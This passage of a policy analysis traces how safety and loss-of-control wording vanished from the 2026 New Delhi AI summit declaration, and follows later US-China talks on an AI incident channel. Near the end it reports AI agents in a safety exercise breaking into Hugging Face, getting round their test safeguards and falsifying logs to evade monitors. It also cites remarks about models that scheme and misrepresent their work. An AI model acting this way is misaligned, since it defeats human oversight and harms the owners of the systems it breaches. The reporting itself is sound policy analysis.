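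In both cases, someone with a specific task reused the wording. No one did the same with paragraph 1.4. The ministers gave no institution responsibility for it, and the leaders' text and the companies' commitments from the same summit were easier to cite. The first draft of the EU code calls for companies to define a level of risk that would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", which closely resembles what the companies had promised in Seoul.

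The code's drafters then asked for advice on what those levels should be: "Is there already a nascent standard or a consensus forming?" They asked in November 2024, three months before the ministers' deadline for proposals on thresholds. Governments had not agreed on even a rough answer that the drafters could have used in a document with legal weight, so the drafters left each company to define its own levels and justify them to the AI Office.

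## New Delhi, February 2026: how the declaration was drafted and what it says

The security passage in the New Delhi declaration does not mention loss of control. It was written by 10 February 2026 and did not change before leaders met on 19 February. Documents from the preparations show that the word "safety" disappeared from the summit's main texts between mid-December and 10 February. They do not show that any government proposed a sentence about AI systems evading human oversight.

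### The drafts in the EU's files

The papers from the EU's consultation of its member states are the best record of the drafting. The earliest is the Council of the European Union's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026), dated 15 January. The Austrian Parliament's register lists its title but not its contents. The title refers to "a statement or declaration" and "possible related documents", so in mid-January the Commission either did not know what form the text would take or preferred to leave that open. National delegates were to discuss the paper on 22 January.

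By 10 February, less than four weeks after the Commission announced that it intended to start talks, the Council of the European Union had a "revised" declaration to circulate. The version for approval, the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), followed three days later. It has the same wording, including the misspelling "complimentarily" in the preamble.

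India's Ministry of External Affairs released the final text on 21 February. It corrects the misspelling and a grammatical slip, adds a comma, and changes the spelling of "centered". It also names the endorsing governments and refers to "the participants from countries and international organizations", without the number that the drafts had left blank. Nothing else changed, and the two paragraphs under "Secure and Trusted AI" are word for word the same in all three versions.

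Journalists were still waiting for the declaration on the afternoon of Saturday 21 February, a day after they had expected it, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The wording had not changed for more than a week, so a last-minute dispute over safety is very unlikely. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, had said on the Friday that there was "huge consensus" on the text but declined to describe it. He also said that more than 70 signatories had joined and that he hoped to pass 80, so India was probably using the extra day to collect endorsements.

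The 10 February version was already a revision, and no earlier one appears to be public, so the drafts cannot show whether India's first text contained safety wording that was later removed. The best substitute for an earlier draft is material from the working group that prepared this part of the declaration.

### From "safe" to "secure"

India organised the preparations around seven working groups. Brazil and Japan co-chaired the one on "Safe and Trusted AI", and Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian university IIT Madras, led it. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a podcast from Carnegie India, Ravindran said that the group consisted only of countries and international organisations, with no companies.

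The group met in Chennai on 10 and 11 December 2025. Mohammad Safirulla, a director of the government's AI programme, said that its discussions would "feed directly" into outcomes for the leaders' declaration, according to a press release from IIT Madras (2025). The words "safe" and "safety" appear throughout the release, but two months later they were gone from the draft declaration, along with "inclusion".

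| In the preparations | In the draft of 10 February and the final text |
|---|---|
| Working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" | Heading "Secure and Trusted AI" |
| "AI Safety Commons" | "Trusted AI Commons" |
| Working group on "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" | Heading "Access for Social Empowerment" |

The names of the working groups come from *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a detailed reference page on Sunil Abraham's website. The other five headings in the declaration stay close to the names of their groups. The preamble also omits the word "safe", calling the subject of Ravindran's group "trustworthiness of AI systems".

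Any one of these changes could be an editor's preference, but together they look deliberate, as if someone had decided that neither "safe" nor "inclusion" should appear. American officials had reportedly objected to the word "inclusive" in Paris a year earlier, which makes it plausible that they influenced the wording. But India could also have left both words out of its first draft because it expected objections, without any government having to ask.

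The word "safe" is missing from the declaration. Even if it had kept the group's vocabulary and mentioned "safety" several times, the declaration might still have left out loss of control, the danger that the Seoul ministers had described. According to the press release, participants in Chennai discussed the growing number of AI safety incidents, the shortage of shared tools for developing countries, and ways of turning principles of responsible AI into practice. The release does not mention systems that escape control.

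### The AI Safety Commons gets a new name

The group's main proposal was a shared online collection of tools for testing AI systems. At the Chennai meeting it was called the AI Safety Commons, and one panel discussed its significance for the Global South. By 10 February the draft declaration called it the Trusted AI Commons. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the government's list of summit documents, also uses the new name.

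The official documents confirm that the name changed sometime within a period of about two months, but they do not explain why. The only published explanation seems to be in DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a briefing from an international consultancy. It reports that the change came "during negotiations" and gives it as an example of provisions that "appear to have been softened under external pressure". The consultancy names neither a source nor the government that applied the pressure. Its staff may well have heard this account from people in the talks, but outsiders cannot check it.

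"During negotiations" is also vague. If DGA Group means the talks on the declaration, the change probably came in January or early February. But the working group was made up of governments, so its members could have negotiated the new name among themselves. Ravindran said he and his co-chairs never disagreed about the substance of their proposals but did discuss "what the wording should be".

While defending the summit as a whole, he also made an argument that would justify the new name. "Trust is broader than safety," he said, because people must also be able to see that an AI system is safe. This is a reasonable point about getting hospitals or schools to adopt AI, but it applies less well to loss of control, since a system that deceives its overseers may seem entirely trustworthy to its users.

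The new name does not seem to have changed the Commons' purpose. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a research centre in Kochi, still describes the Commons' contents as "technical AI safety resources". They include benchmarks, auditing tools, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Countries can take what they need and adapt it to their own rules. India is to host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group is to meet twice a year.

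A collection like this could hold tests for deception or self-copying, but CPPR does not mention any. It gives the example of a country such as Nigeria or Tanzania checking whether an AI system its government plans to buy is fair. Ravindran likewise said that developing countries lack the data and benchmarks to test AI systems for use at home. The tests that wealthier countries' institutes run on frontier models would do little to fill these gaps.

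Lack of money limits the Commons more immediately than vocabulary does. Ravindran said that the Commons had not received enough funding to develop its own tools, so it would begin by making other people's work easier to find. In June 2026, four months after the summit, he still expected the launch to be announced "soon".

His group also wrote a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. He described it as a list of issues a national policy should address, and said almost none of those countries would have supported anything prescriptive. In the declaration, governments "recognize" the development of the Commons and its guidance note, and call both voluntary.

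### What the "Secure and Trusted AI" paragraphs say

Apart from the sentence on the Commons, the declaration has two sentences on the subject. In the first, governments call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They give trust and benefits as the reasons for making AI secure, and do not mention any harm they want to prevent.

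The second sentence is harder to follow. The governments note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but do not say what these are aspects of, who should study them or what might go wrong. CEPA, a Washington think tank, shortens the phrase to "potential security aspects remain important", which makes the statement firmer. The governments wrote only that it remains important to deepen understanding of these potential aspects.

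The governments then recognise the importance of four things:

- "security in AI systems"
- "industry-led voluntary measures"
- "the adoption of technical solutions"
- "appropriate policy frameworks" that enable innovation and promote the public interest.

In the original, "and" comes before each of the last two items. A drafter may have added the policy frameworks to a list another drafter had finished, perhaps because a government wanted regulation mentioned. The repetition could equally be careless writing, like the misspelling in the preamble.

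Each item leaves governments free to carry on more or less as before. Voluntary measures led by industry would include the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, though the declaration does not mention those frameworks. A technical solution could range from encryption to software that monitors an AI agent. A government could call its policy framework appropriate whether it had strict AI laws or none.

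The rest of the declaration is just as cautious. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a few pages. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. CEPA noted that it creates no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. The same is true of most of what governments had agreed at earlier summits. The Seoul ministers' statement did not require testing either, but it was more useful because it described specific dangers.

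### Whether "security" could cover loss of control

People who work on AI often distinguish security from safety by where the danger comes from. Security usually means protecting a system against people who want to attack, steal or abuse it, such as a thief who copies a model's weights. Safety means preventing the system from causing harm, for example by lying to its developer, even when everyone is using it as intended.

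Readers outside the field often treat the words as interchangeable. The news service MLex obtained the draft the EU was considering and summarised it on 20 February in *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026). According to the summary, governments wanted to ensure that AI was "safe and trustworthy". The EU's drafts of 10 and 13 February do not contain the word "safe", so MLex put back a word that the drafters had apparently deliberately avoided.

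Some specialists do use "security" broadly enough to include loss of control. The EU's code of practice counts AI models among possible "insider threats", and Britain's renamed AI Security Institute continued to test whether models could copy themselves. An AI agent that exploits a software flaw to escape its test environment acts like a human intruder, and an engineer would try to stop both in much the same way.

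A government could therefore argue that "security in AI systems" includes loss of control, but the rest of the declaration does not support that reading. It does not mention systems acting against their operators' wishes, human oversight, misalignment or frontier models. The argument is also stronger for some loss-of-control risks than for others. A model breaking out of a computer is easy to describe as a security breach, but a model hiding its abilities during a test is harder to describe that way because it has not broken into anything.

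The declaration's promise to deepen understanding of security is vague, but officials can still use it to justify continuing their work. If a minister asks why a national institute is studying deceptive models, its staff can point to that promise. But they could not cite the declaration as evidence that governments accept that AI might evade human oversight, as they could with paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul ministerial statement.

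The governments replaced safety with security, so it is inaccurate to say, as Singh and colleagues do in their essays for Carnegie India, that India "broadened the earlier focus on safety" to address the security implications of AI. Security was not a new subject either, since the Bletchley Declaration had already covered cybersecurity.

The governments did not mention loss of control in the New Delhi declaration, so they did not explain it or call it severe. The closest thing to a task in the text is deepening the understanding of security, which they did not assign to anyone.

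The Paris statement had also failed on all four, but it praised the earlier summits' work on AI safety. The New Delhi Declaration mentions neither the earlier summits nor the second International AI Safety Report, for which Vaishnaw had written a foreword. It welcomes an "International Network of AI for Science Institutions", which is meant to help scientists use AI in their research and is separate from the similarly named network of AI safety institutes.

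### What the word counts can show

Singh and colleagues' count of references to AI safety is the most convenient summary of this change. The page on Sunil Abraham's website gives another count, and the two differ widely for the first two summits.

| Summit | Singh and colleagues, "AI safety" | Sunil Abraham's website, "safety" or "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 82 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 38 |
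| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 6 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 |

Singh and colleagues' count of zero for New Delhi is correct whether one counts "safe", "safety" or "AI safety". Their count of six for Paris is correct only if it includes every use of "safe" and "safety". The phrase "AI safety" appears twice in the Paris statement, including once in the name of the Bletchley summit. Singh and colleagues do not state their counting rule, so readers cannot tell whether they applied the same one to Bletchley and Seoul.

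The website's figures probably cover more documents, since it refers to "major outcome documents" and 82 would be far too many for the Bletchley Declaration alone if 15 is roughly right. Its table also contains at least one error. It lists no words beginning with "open" for New Delhi, although the declaration recommends "open-source AI applications".

Singh and colleagues leave out the Seoul ministerial statement. Including it would raise the Seoul total and make the later fall look steeper. The total still would not reflect the loss of the phrase "evade human oversight", which contains neither "safe" nor "safety".

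The word "safe" does not appear in the declaration, even though it drew on the work of a group called "Safe and Trusted AI". A drop from 15 uses to 14 could come from a shorter document or a different drafter, but a drop to zero is hard to explain unless someone avoided the word. The count does not show who avoided it, or whether they objected to the word or to the subject.

Attempts to measure the whole summit face the same difficulty. Ravindran rejected the claim that New Delhi had sidelined safety, and estimated that more than 60% of its events and discussions dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". That category is wide enough to include a session on cheaper computing power for universities, so even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't show how much of the summit dealt with loss of control.

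DGA Group reported that loss of control was "much discussed at side-bar events" during the week, along with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but was largely absent from the high-level public discussions among political and industry leaders. The Paris summit had much the same split between side events and leaders' public discussions.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is one of very few people to have attended all four summits. In *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), he argues that the attention to crops, jobs and public services in New Delhi did not dilute the safety agenda, because the rest of the world has to be able to take part in that agenda. He also thinks that governments and companies still do not take loss of control seriously enough, and points to early evidence of models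 that scheme and misrepresent what they are doing. These views are compatible, since a declaration about development could also have included a sentence on control.

### The companies' commitments

On 19 February, Vaishnaw announced a separate set of promises by AI companies, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. The name "Frontier AI Impact Commitments" recalls Seoul's Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with "Impact" in place of "Safety". Singh and colleagues count thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI.

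The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to test their systems better in languages and cultural settings that developers tend to neglect. Another consultancy, The Asia Group, writes in its briefing *The Big Picture* that it expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7.

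Neither promise concerns loss of control. Unlike the commitments companies made in Seoul, the New Delhi commitments set no thresholds and specify no circumstances in which a company should hold a model back. They do not cancel the Seoul promises, but they do not renew them or address whether companies kept them. India's National e-Governance Division (NeGD, 2026) summarises the new commitments as transparency about real-world uses of AI and "multilingual and inclusive AI solutions", without mentioning safety.

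The promises could still produce evidence relevant to control. Usage data might show how many decisions people are handing over to AI systems, which researchers would need to know to study passive loss of control. Tests in more languages might show that a safeguard works in English but fails in Tamil. DGA Group describes this second promise as extending "safety testing" to other languages, so at least one observer understood it as partly about safety. But a company could keep both promises without checking whether its models deceive the people overseeing them.

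Ravindran defended the commitments, arguing that nobody can know which problems to worry about without measuring them first. He acknowledged that the organisers had "kept the commitments lightweight", and said that two companies had still declined to sign.

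## New Delhi, February 2026: what each government wanted and why the United States signed

India wanted as many endorsements as possible for the New Delhi Declaration, and it got them from governments that disagreed sharply about AI policy. Their speeches and press releases show fairly clearly what each wanted from the summit, but less clearly why the declaration does not mention loss of control, because officials said little in public about the wording.

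### India

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, said the world "has confidence in India's role in the new AI age" (Perrigo, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, 2026). Posters across Delhi said that for India, AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE". The first summit was a closed event, but India admitted hundreds of thousands of people. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in Vaishnaw's ministry, called this a deliberate effort to democratise the summit, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

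India's officials wanted AI to reach farms, clinics and schools, and they wanted poorer countries to have the computing power and data to use it. India's government said it had delayed the declaration by a day to maximise the number of signatories, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India claim that India did not push for safety in the declaration. Their institute was a "knowledge partner" to the summit's working group on economic growth and social good, so they had some access to the organisers. But a different group handled safety, and Singh and colleagues give no source for the claim. They also offer it as a caveat to their praise of India for staying committed to discussing safety with other developing countries.

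### The United States

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office and led the American delegation, told the summit on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." India released the declaration the next day, and the United States was among its endorsers.

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He welcomed the summits' move from safety to action to impact, but doubted that the change was much more than "cosmetic". He said the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance still had an atmosphere of fear, and he warned governments against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts. He did not mention the declaration, which created no duties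 and which a critic could easily have called purely symbolic too.

On the same day, the United States and India signed a bilateral declaration on AI. It supplemented Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for chips and minerals that India had just joined. Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026) reprints the text. The two governments wanted to move beyond "the paralysis of fear" and pursue an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". They used the word "risk", which does not appear in the summit declaration, to describe the possibility that the free world might fail to lead in AI. NDTV's *India US unveil ambitious AI pact to shape global tech order* reported that they had called this the "greatest" risk, but the wording in the reprinted text is "a significant risk".

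Kratsios gave no reason for endorsing the summit declaration. In his speech, he said that lack of trust was limiting the use of AI in America, and that policy frameworks protecting the public interest were needed to earn that trust. The declaration also connects secure AI with trust, and trust with economic benefits. It recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that enable innovation. An official summary quoted in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) adds respect for national sovereignty, another of his themes. His speech suggests that he could have endorsed nearly all of this without changing his position.

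Brookings suggests that the endorsement may show that the United States is somewhat open to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration opposes binding rules and new international bodies. This reading would resolve the apparent contradiction with Kratsios's speech, but it does not fully explain why the United States signed in New Delhi and not in Paris, since the Paris statement was also non-binding.

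The wording had changed in ways that suited Washington. American officials had reportedly disliked "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the Paris statement. DGA Group noted that the word "inclusivity" does not appear in the New Delhi text. The passage on natural resources calls for energy-efficient systems, which a government can support just to save money.

Washington also had more to gain from pleasing the host. Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described the two countries as "resetting ties after a turbulent year". Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, traced some of the friction to India's purchases of Russian oil. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, argued in a brief that India's engineers, data and large market made it indispensable to America's plan to export its chips, models and software.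 Kratsios brought senior officials from the commerce and state departments, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). It is a fairly safe inference that the Americans, having just signed two agreements with India, would have found it awkward to refuse the host's main declaration, especially one that required so little of them.

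### Britain

Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its complaints in Paris about too little clarity on global governance and too little attention to hard questions of national security. The New Delhi text addresses neither complaint. *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, criticises the text for setting out principles without accountability mechanisms or means of enforcement. The text's sentence on the "potential security aspects" of AI identifies no threat. The Paris statement had at least commended earlier work on AI safety.

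The British government does not seem to have explained publicly why it signed. During the Paris summit, a Downing Street spokesman said that Britain would only sign up to initiatives "in the UK's national interests", according to Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025). That condition would fit almost any decision, so it does not explain why Britain signed in New Delhi.

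The heading "Secure and Trusted AI" did not supply the detail that Britain had found missing a year earlier. A British official could still have cited it to defend Britain's signature, since Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute.

A simpler explanation is that Britain follows the United States on these texts, and the United States signed this time. That fits Britain's decisions at both summits, while the objections it gave in 2025 explain only its refusal in Paris. Two decisions are limited evidence, however, and Britain had other reasons to sign. Its refusal had brought criticism at home. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the government risked undercutting its standing as a leader on safe and trustworthy AI. In New Delhi, staying out would have left Britain as the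 only G7 country that had not signed.

### The EU, France and China

The EU announced its endorsement before India had published the declaration. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (20 February 2026) said the endorsement reaffirmed a commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". Kratsios rejected global governance the same day, and the EU and the United States then endorsed the same text.

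The Commission mentioned no reservations. DGA Group wrote that the EU had "reportedly" withheld support for particular summit initiatives because it thought they duplicated UN mechanisms, but did not identify the initiatives or its source. If DGA Group is right, the EU's reservations were about overlapping bodies and are not evidence that European officials asked for stronger wording on safety.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, spoke mainly about independence. He praised India's "deliberate sovereign choice" to develop small language models that run on smartphones, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS. DGA Group reported that he wanted neither France nor India to depend on a "totally U.S." or "totally Chinese" model. He also discussed child safety with Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Based on published accounts of his visit,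 France appears to have been content to leave severe risks out of the declaration, as it was in Paris.

China, which had sent a vice premier to Paris, sent a smaller delegation to New Delhi, led by Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology. He promoted open-source AI and closer cooperation on global governance, mostly repeating earlier Chinese positions, according to IAPS. Perrigo described China as "all but absent". The summit coincided with Chinese New Year, which may be enough to explain the low turnout, although China and India are also strategic rivals.

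China signed nonetheless. A text about sharing the benefits of AI suited China's message that AI should be a "public good" for developing countries. China's technical framework contains a vivid passage on AI competing with people for control, but the subject does not appear in the published summaries of Chen's remarks.

### How many endorsed it

Vaishnaw had expected at least 70 signatories. India's IT ministry counted 88 on the day of release, and the number rose over the following weeks.

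| Date | Countries and organisations | Added since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 88 | |
| 23 February | 89 | Bangladesh |
| 24 February | 91 | Costa Rica and Guatemala |
| By 12 March | 92 | Colombia |

According to IANS, the ministry published the counts for 21 and 24 February and named the three countries that joined in between. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) gives the count of 89. Bangladesh must have been the first of the three to join, because the Indian embassy's list of 89 lacks only Costa Rica, Guatemala and Colombia. On 12 March, Brookings wrote that the United States had joined 91 others, which matches the foreign ministry's list of 92.

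Two of the 92 are organisations, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. This explains why Khaleej Times reported 86 countries on the first day. Singh and colleagues count the organisations twice by reporting 92 countries plus the two organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) seems to make a similar mistake with "89 countries and the EU".

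MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, noted that the endorsers include Russia and Iran. Few recent political texts have the support of the United States, Russia, China and Iran all at once.

### Did the United States have the wording removed?

No American comment on a draft is public, and no negotiator has said on the record what Washington asked for. Either would settle this question. An earlier Indian draft that mentioned loss of control would at least show that there had been something to remove, but no such draft is public either.

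There is strong evidence that the United States had a motive to resist loss-of-control wording. Kratsios attacked "safety and speculative risks" at the summit, and his government had declined that same month to endorse the second *International AI Safety Report*. If India had proposed the Seoul ministers' sentence on systems that evade human oversight, American officials would probably have resisted it.

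The best evidence of an actual intervention is DGA Group's unsourced report that outside pressure appeared to have softened parts of the text. DGA Group did not name any government. The EU was reportedly resisting some of the summit's initiatives, and dozens of other governments could comment on the text.

One of the consultancy's examples is the missing word "inclusivity". Inclusivity was a central theme of Modi's own speech, so India is unlikely to have avoided the word out of dislike. Given the reported American complaints in Paris, it is reasonable to guess that Washington influenced the vocabulary.

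This reasoning does not apply to loss of control, which Indian officials had never made a theme of the summit. No named official has publicly described an American veto, and neither DGA Group nor Singh and colleagues claim there was one. The United States may well have objected to the word "safety", but there is little evidence that it had a sentence on loss of control removed.

### Did India prefer to leave it out?

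India wrote the draft, so it could have left out loss of control by its own choice, without any negotiation. A first draft that didn't mention it would be the best evidence. An Indian official could also confirm that nobody had proposed such wording.

Public evidence of India's preference dates from well before the summit. In a 2025 commentary, the Atlantic Council noted that India had chosen "impact" as its theme where Britain had chosen safety. An organiser of the summit later said that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley Park. India then signed the bilateral declaration containing the "paralysis of fear" passage. The passage sounds more like an American speech than an Indian one, but India could have asked for milder language.

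Other governments later agreed to a milder text. The matching passage in the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, begins with a desire to promote "entrepreneurship and innovation for our mutual prosperity", and its opening no longer mentions fear. In June 2026 an American official said that 35 nations had signed the joint statement, according to the South Asian Herald (2026).

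India's preference explains why the declaration omits loss of control better than it explains why the word "safety" is missing. Indian officials had used that word freely in the working group on "Safe and Trusted AI", and their IT minister had called safety a critical priority in his foreword to the scientific report. They were evidently comfortable with safety when it meant testing whether a system works fairly in local conditions. AI systems that escape human control were never prominent in their plans. If Singh and colleagues are right that India did not push for safety, loss of control was probably the first part of the subject it would have dropped.

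This explanation has the best support, although much of the evidence concerns the summit's theme rather than the drafting. It also does not fully explain the other governments' conduct. Many had endorsed the Seoul wording, and any of them could have asked India to restore it, but there is no public sign that one did.

### Did governments settle for what nearly everyone would sign?

The third possibility is that India looked for wording that almost no government would refuse. Successive drafts would confirm this if a specific phrase disappeared each time a delegation complained, but the surviving drafts cover only the last stage, when the text was already bland.

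India's delay of the release shows how much it valued signatures, though the wording was already fixed. IAPS found that the declaration contained largely aspirational language "drawn from past UN resolutions". Reusing such language is a sensible way to draft for a large group, since most of the governments have accepted it before. *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre, observed that including many participants usually leads to "incessant dilution of language".

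The G7 had also scaled back its concerns about AI safety in favour of messages about prosperity, according to an analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. India therefore had no reason to think that the G7 governments would insist on stronger wording.

But as in Paris, the host could have reused the mild Bletchley phrase "issues of control", so the number of signatories alone does not explain the omission. The government most likely to refuse that wording was the United States, which had changed its position since 2023. Its signature was also one of the most valuable to India, because its absence had dominated coverage of the Paris statement.

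This explanation partly overlaps with the American one. India may have written a text that it expected the United States to sign, in which case American views shaped the wording without any formal objection. That would fit both India's pursuit of signatures and the absence of the word "inclusivity". Even full access to the negotiating papers might not confirm it, because the American influence would not appear in the national comments.

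### How people received the declaration

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She told the news agency AFP that the wide endorsement, and the American signature in particular, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public. Her argument is persuasive about regulation, since the United States rejected global rules and found nothing in the text to refuse. It explains less well why the declaration did not mention loss of control, because some industry leaders were talking about extreme risks that week, and Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international AI body modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear watchdog.

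Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Nolan that people had discussed loss of control, child safety and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. IAPS contrasted the mild declaration with forecasts from AI executives at the summit. Altman thought early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks, could arrive within five years. Both have a commercial interest in such predictions, but one might have expected governments that took them even half seriously to mention the dangers.

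Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and safety campaigner, was kinder, telling AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have some at all. He wanted governments to build on them with binding legal agreements. In Nolan's report, a very similar remark refers to the companies' separate promises, so Russell may not have been praising the declaration itself.

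Marília Maciel argued that the summit had exposed a fragmented world behind its inclusive rhetoric, according to Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*. She thought India had broadened the discussion but that many of its priorities had ended up in voluntary initiatives instead of firm political commitments. On this view, the thin text did too little for development as well as for safety.

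Defenders of the summit put more weight on who took part. In NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute said it was good for the world for people not to see AI only as a race between America and China. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that the summit had made it credible to talk about "happiness, welfare, and flourishing". Singh and colleagues argue that earlier summits had neglected questions that matter to most countries, such as who controls computing power and whether AI works in languages other than English. Brookings says many governments fear being shut out of AI. For those governments, a declaration about access addresses a more immediate problem than a system evading its developers.

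Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued that broad membership can achieve only so much, because companies build the most advanced systems almost entirely in the United States, with a few in China, and other countries have little leverage over how those systems develop. More than 80 additional signatures therefore do little to reduce the danger of losing control of a frontier model, while the American and Chinese ones could matter a great deal. India obtained both, but the text does not ask either government to do anything about that danger.

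## March to December 2026: whether the wording is returning to diplomacy

In the nine months after the New Delhi summit, senior American and Chinese officials began speaking publicly about keeping AI under human control. The two governments also agreed in writing to warn each other about AI incidents, but did not define "incident". Their plainest statements about control came in a closed meeting, a speech and a television interview, and a government can drop such remarks more easily than wording it has agreed with others.

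### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that had endorsed the Paris statement. The agents were taking part in a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report summarised in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

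The agents at Hugging Face did two of the three things the Seoul ministers listed in paragraph 1.4. They circumvented the safeguards around their test and tried to deceive the people monitoring them. VOA does not mention the third, self-copying, or suggest that OpenAI was unable to stop the agents, so the break-in falls short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. But it affected a real company, whereas the evidence available to ministers in 2024 came from laboratories.

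An AI agent's accidental break-in to another country's computers can also look like a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. A government could want to prevent that misunderstanding even if it doubts that AI will ever permanently escape human control.

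### An older idea for a hotline

The United States and China had discussed an emergency channel for AI long before the July break-in. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, where President Xi Jinping appeared serious about setting one up. An American delegation went to Switzerland the next year to pursue it. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns over runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

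Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The United States and China did agree in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

China took runaway AI more seriously in its own AI safety framework, first issued in September 2024. Chinese diplomats may therefore have distrusted the Americans' motives more than they doubted the danger.

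According to Sullivan, the Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. The Los Angeles Times reported that this changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. In May, before President Donald Trump's visit to China, a senior American official said the White House wanted to begin discussing a channel. People in industry and government saw Mythos mainly as a powerful cyberweapon. That is chiefly a fear of misuse, although the newspaper also called the model unpredictable.

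### What the two governments agreed in September

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, came closest to naming loss of control before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. He said the US and China had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). The Seoul ministers had identified similar dangers from non-state actors and from AI systems themselves.

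China's commerce ministry said that Chinese and US officials had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Holding the talks within trade consultations helps to explain why a treasury secretary became the main American spokesman on the subject.

The two governments then published separate accounts of what Trump and Xi had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

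| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

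The American and Chinese accounts differ mostly in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use his term. The Chinese government kept using "AI", as did Xinhua, the state news agency, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

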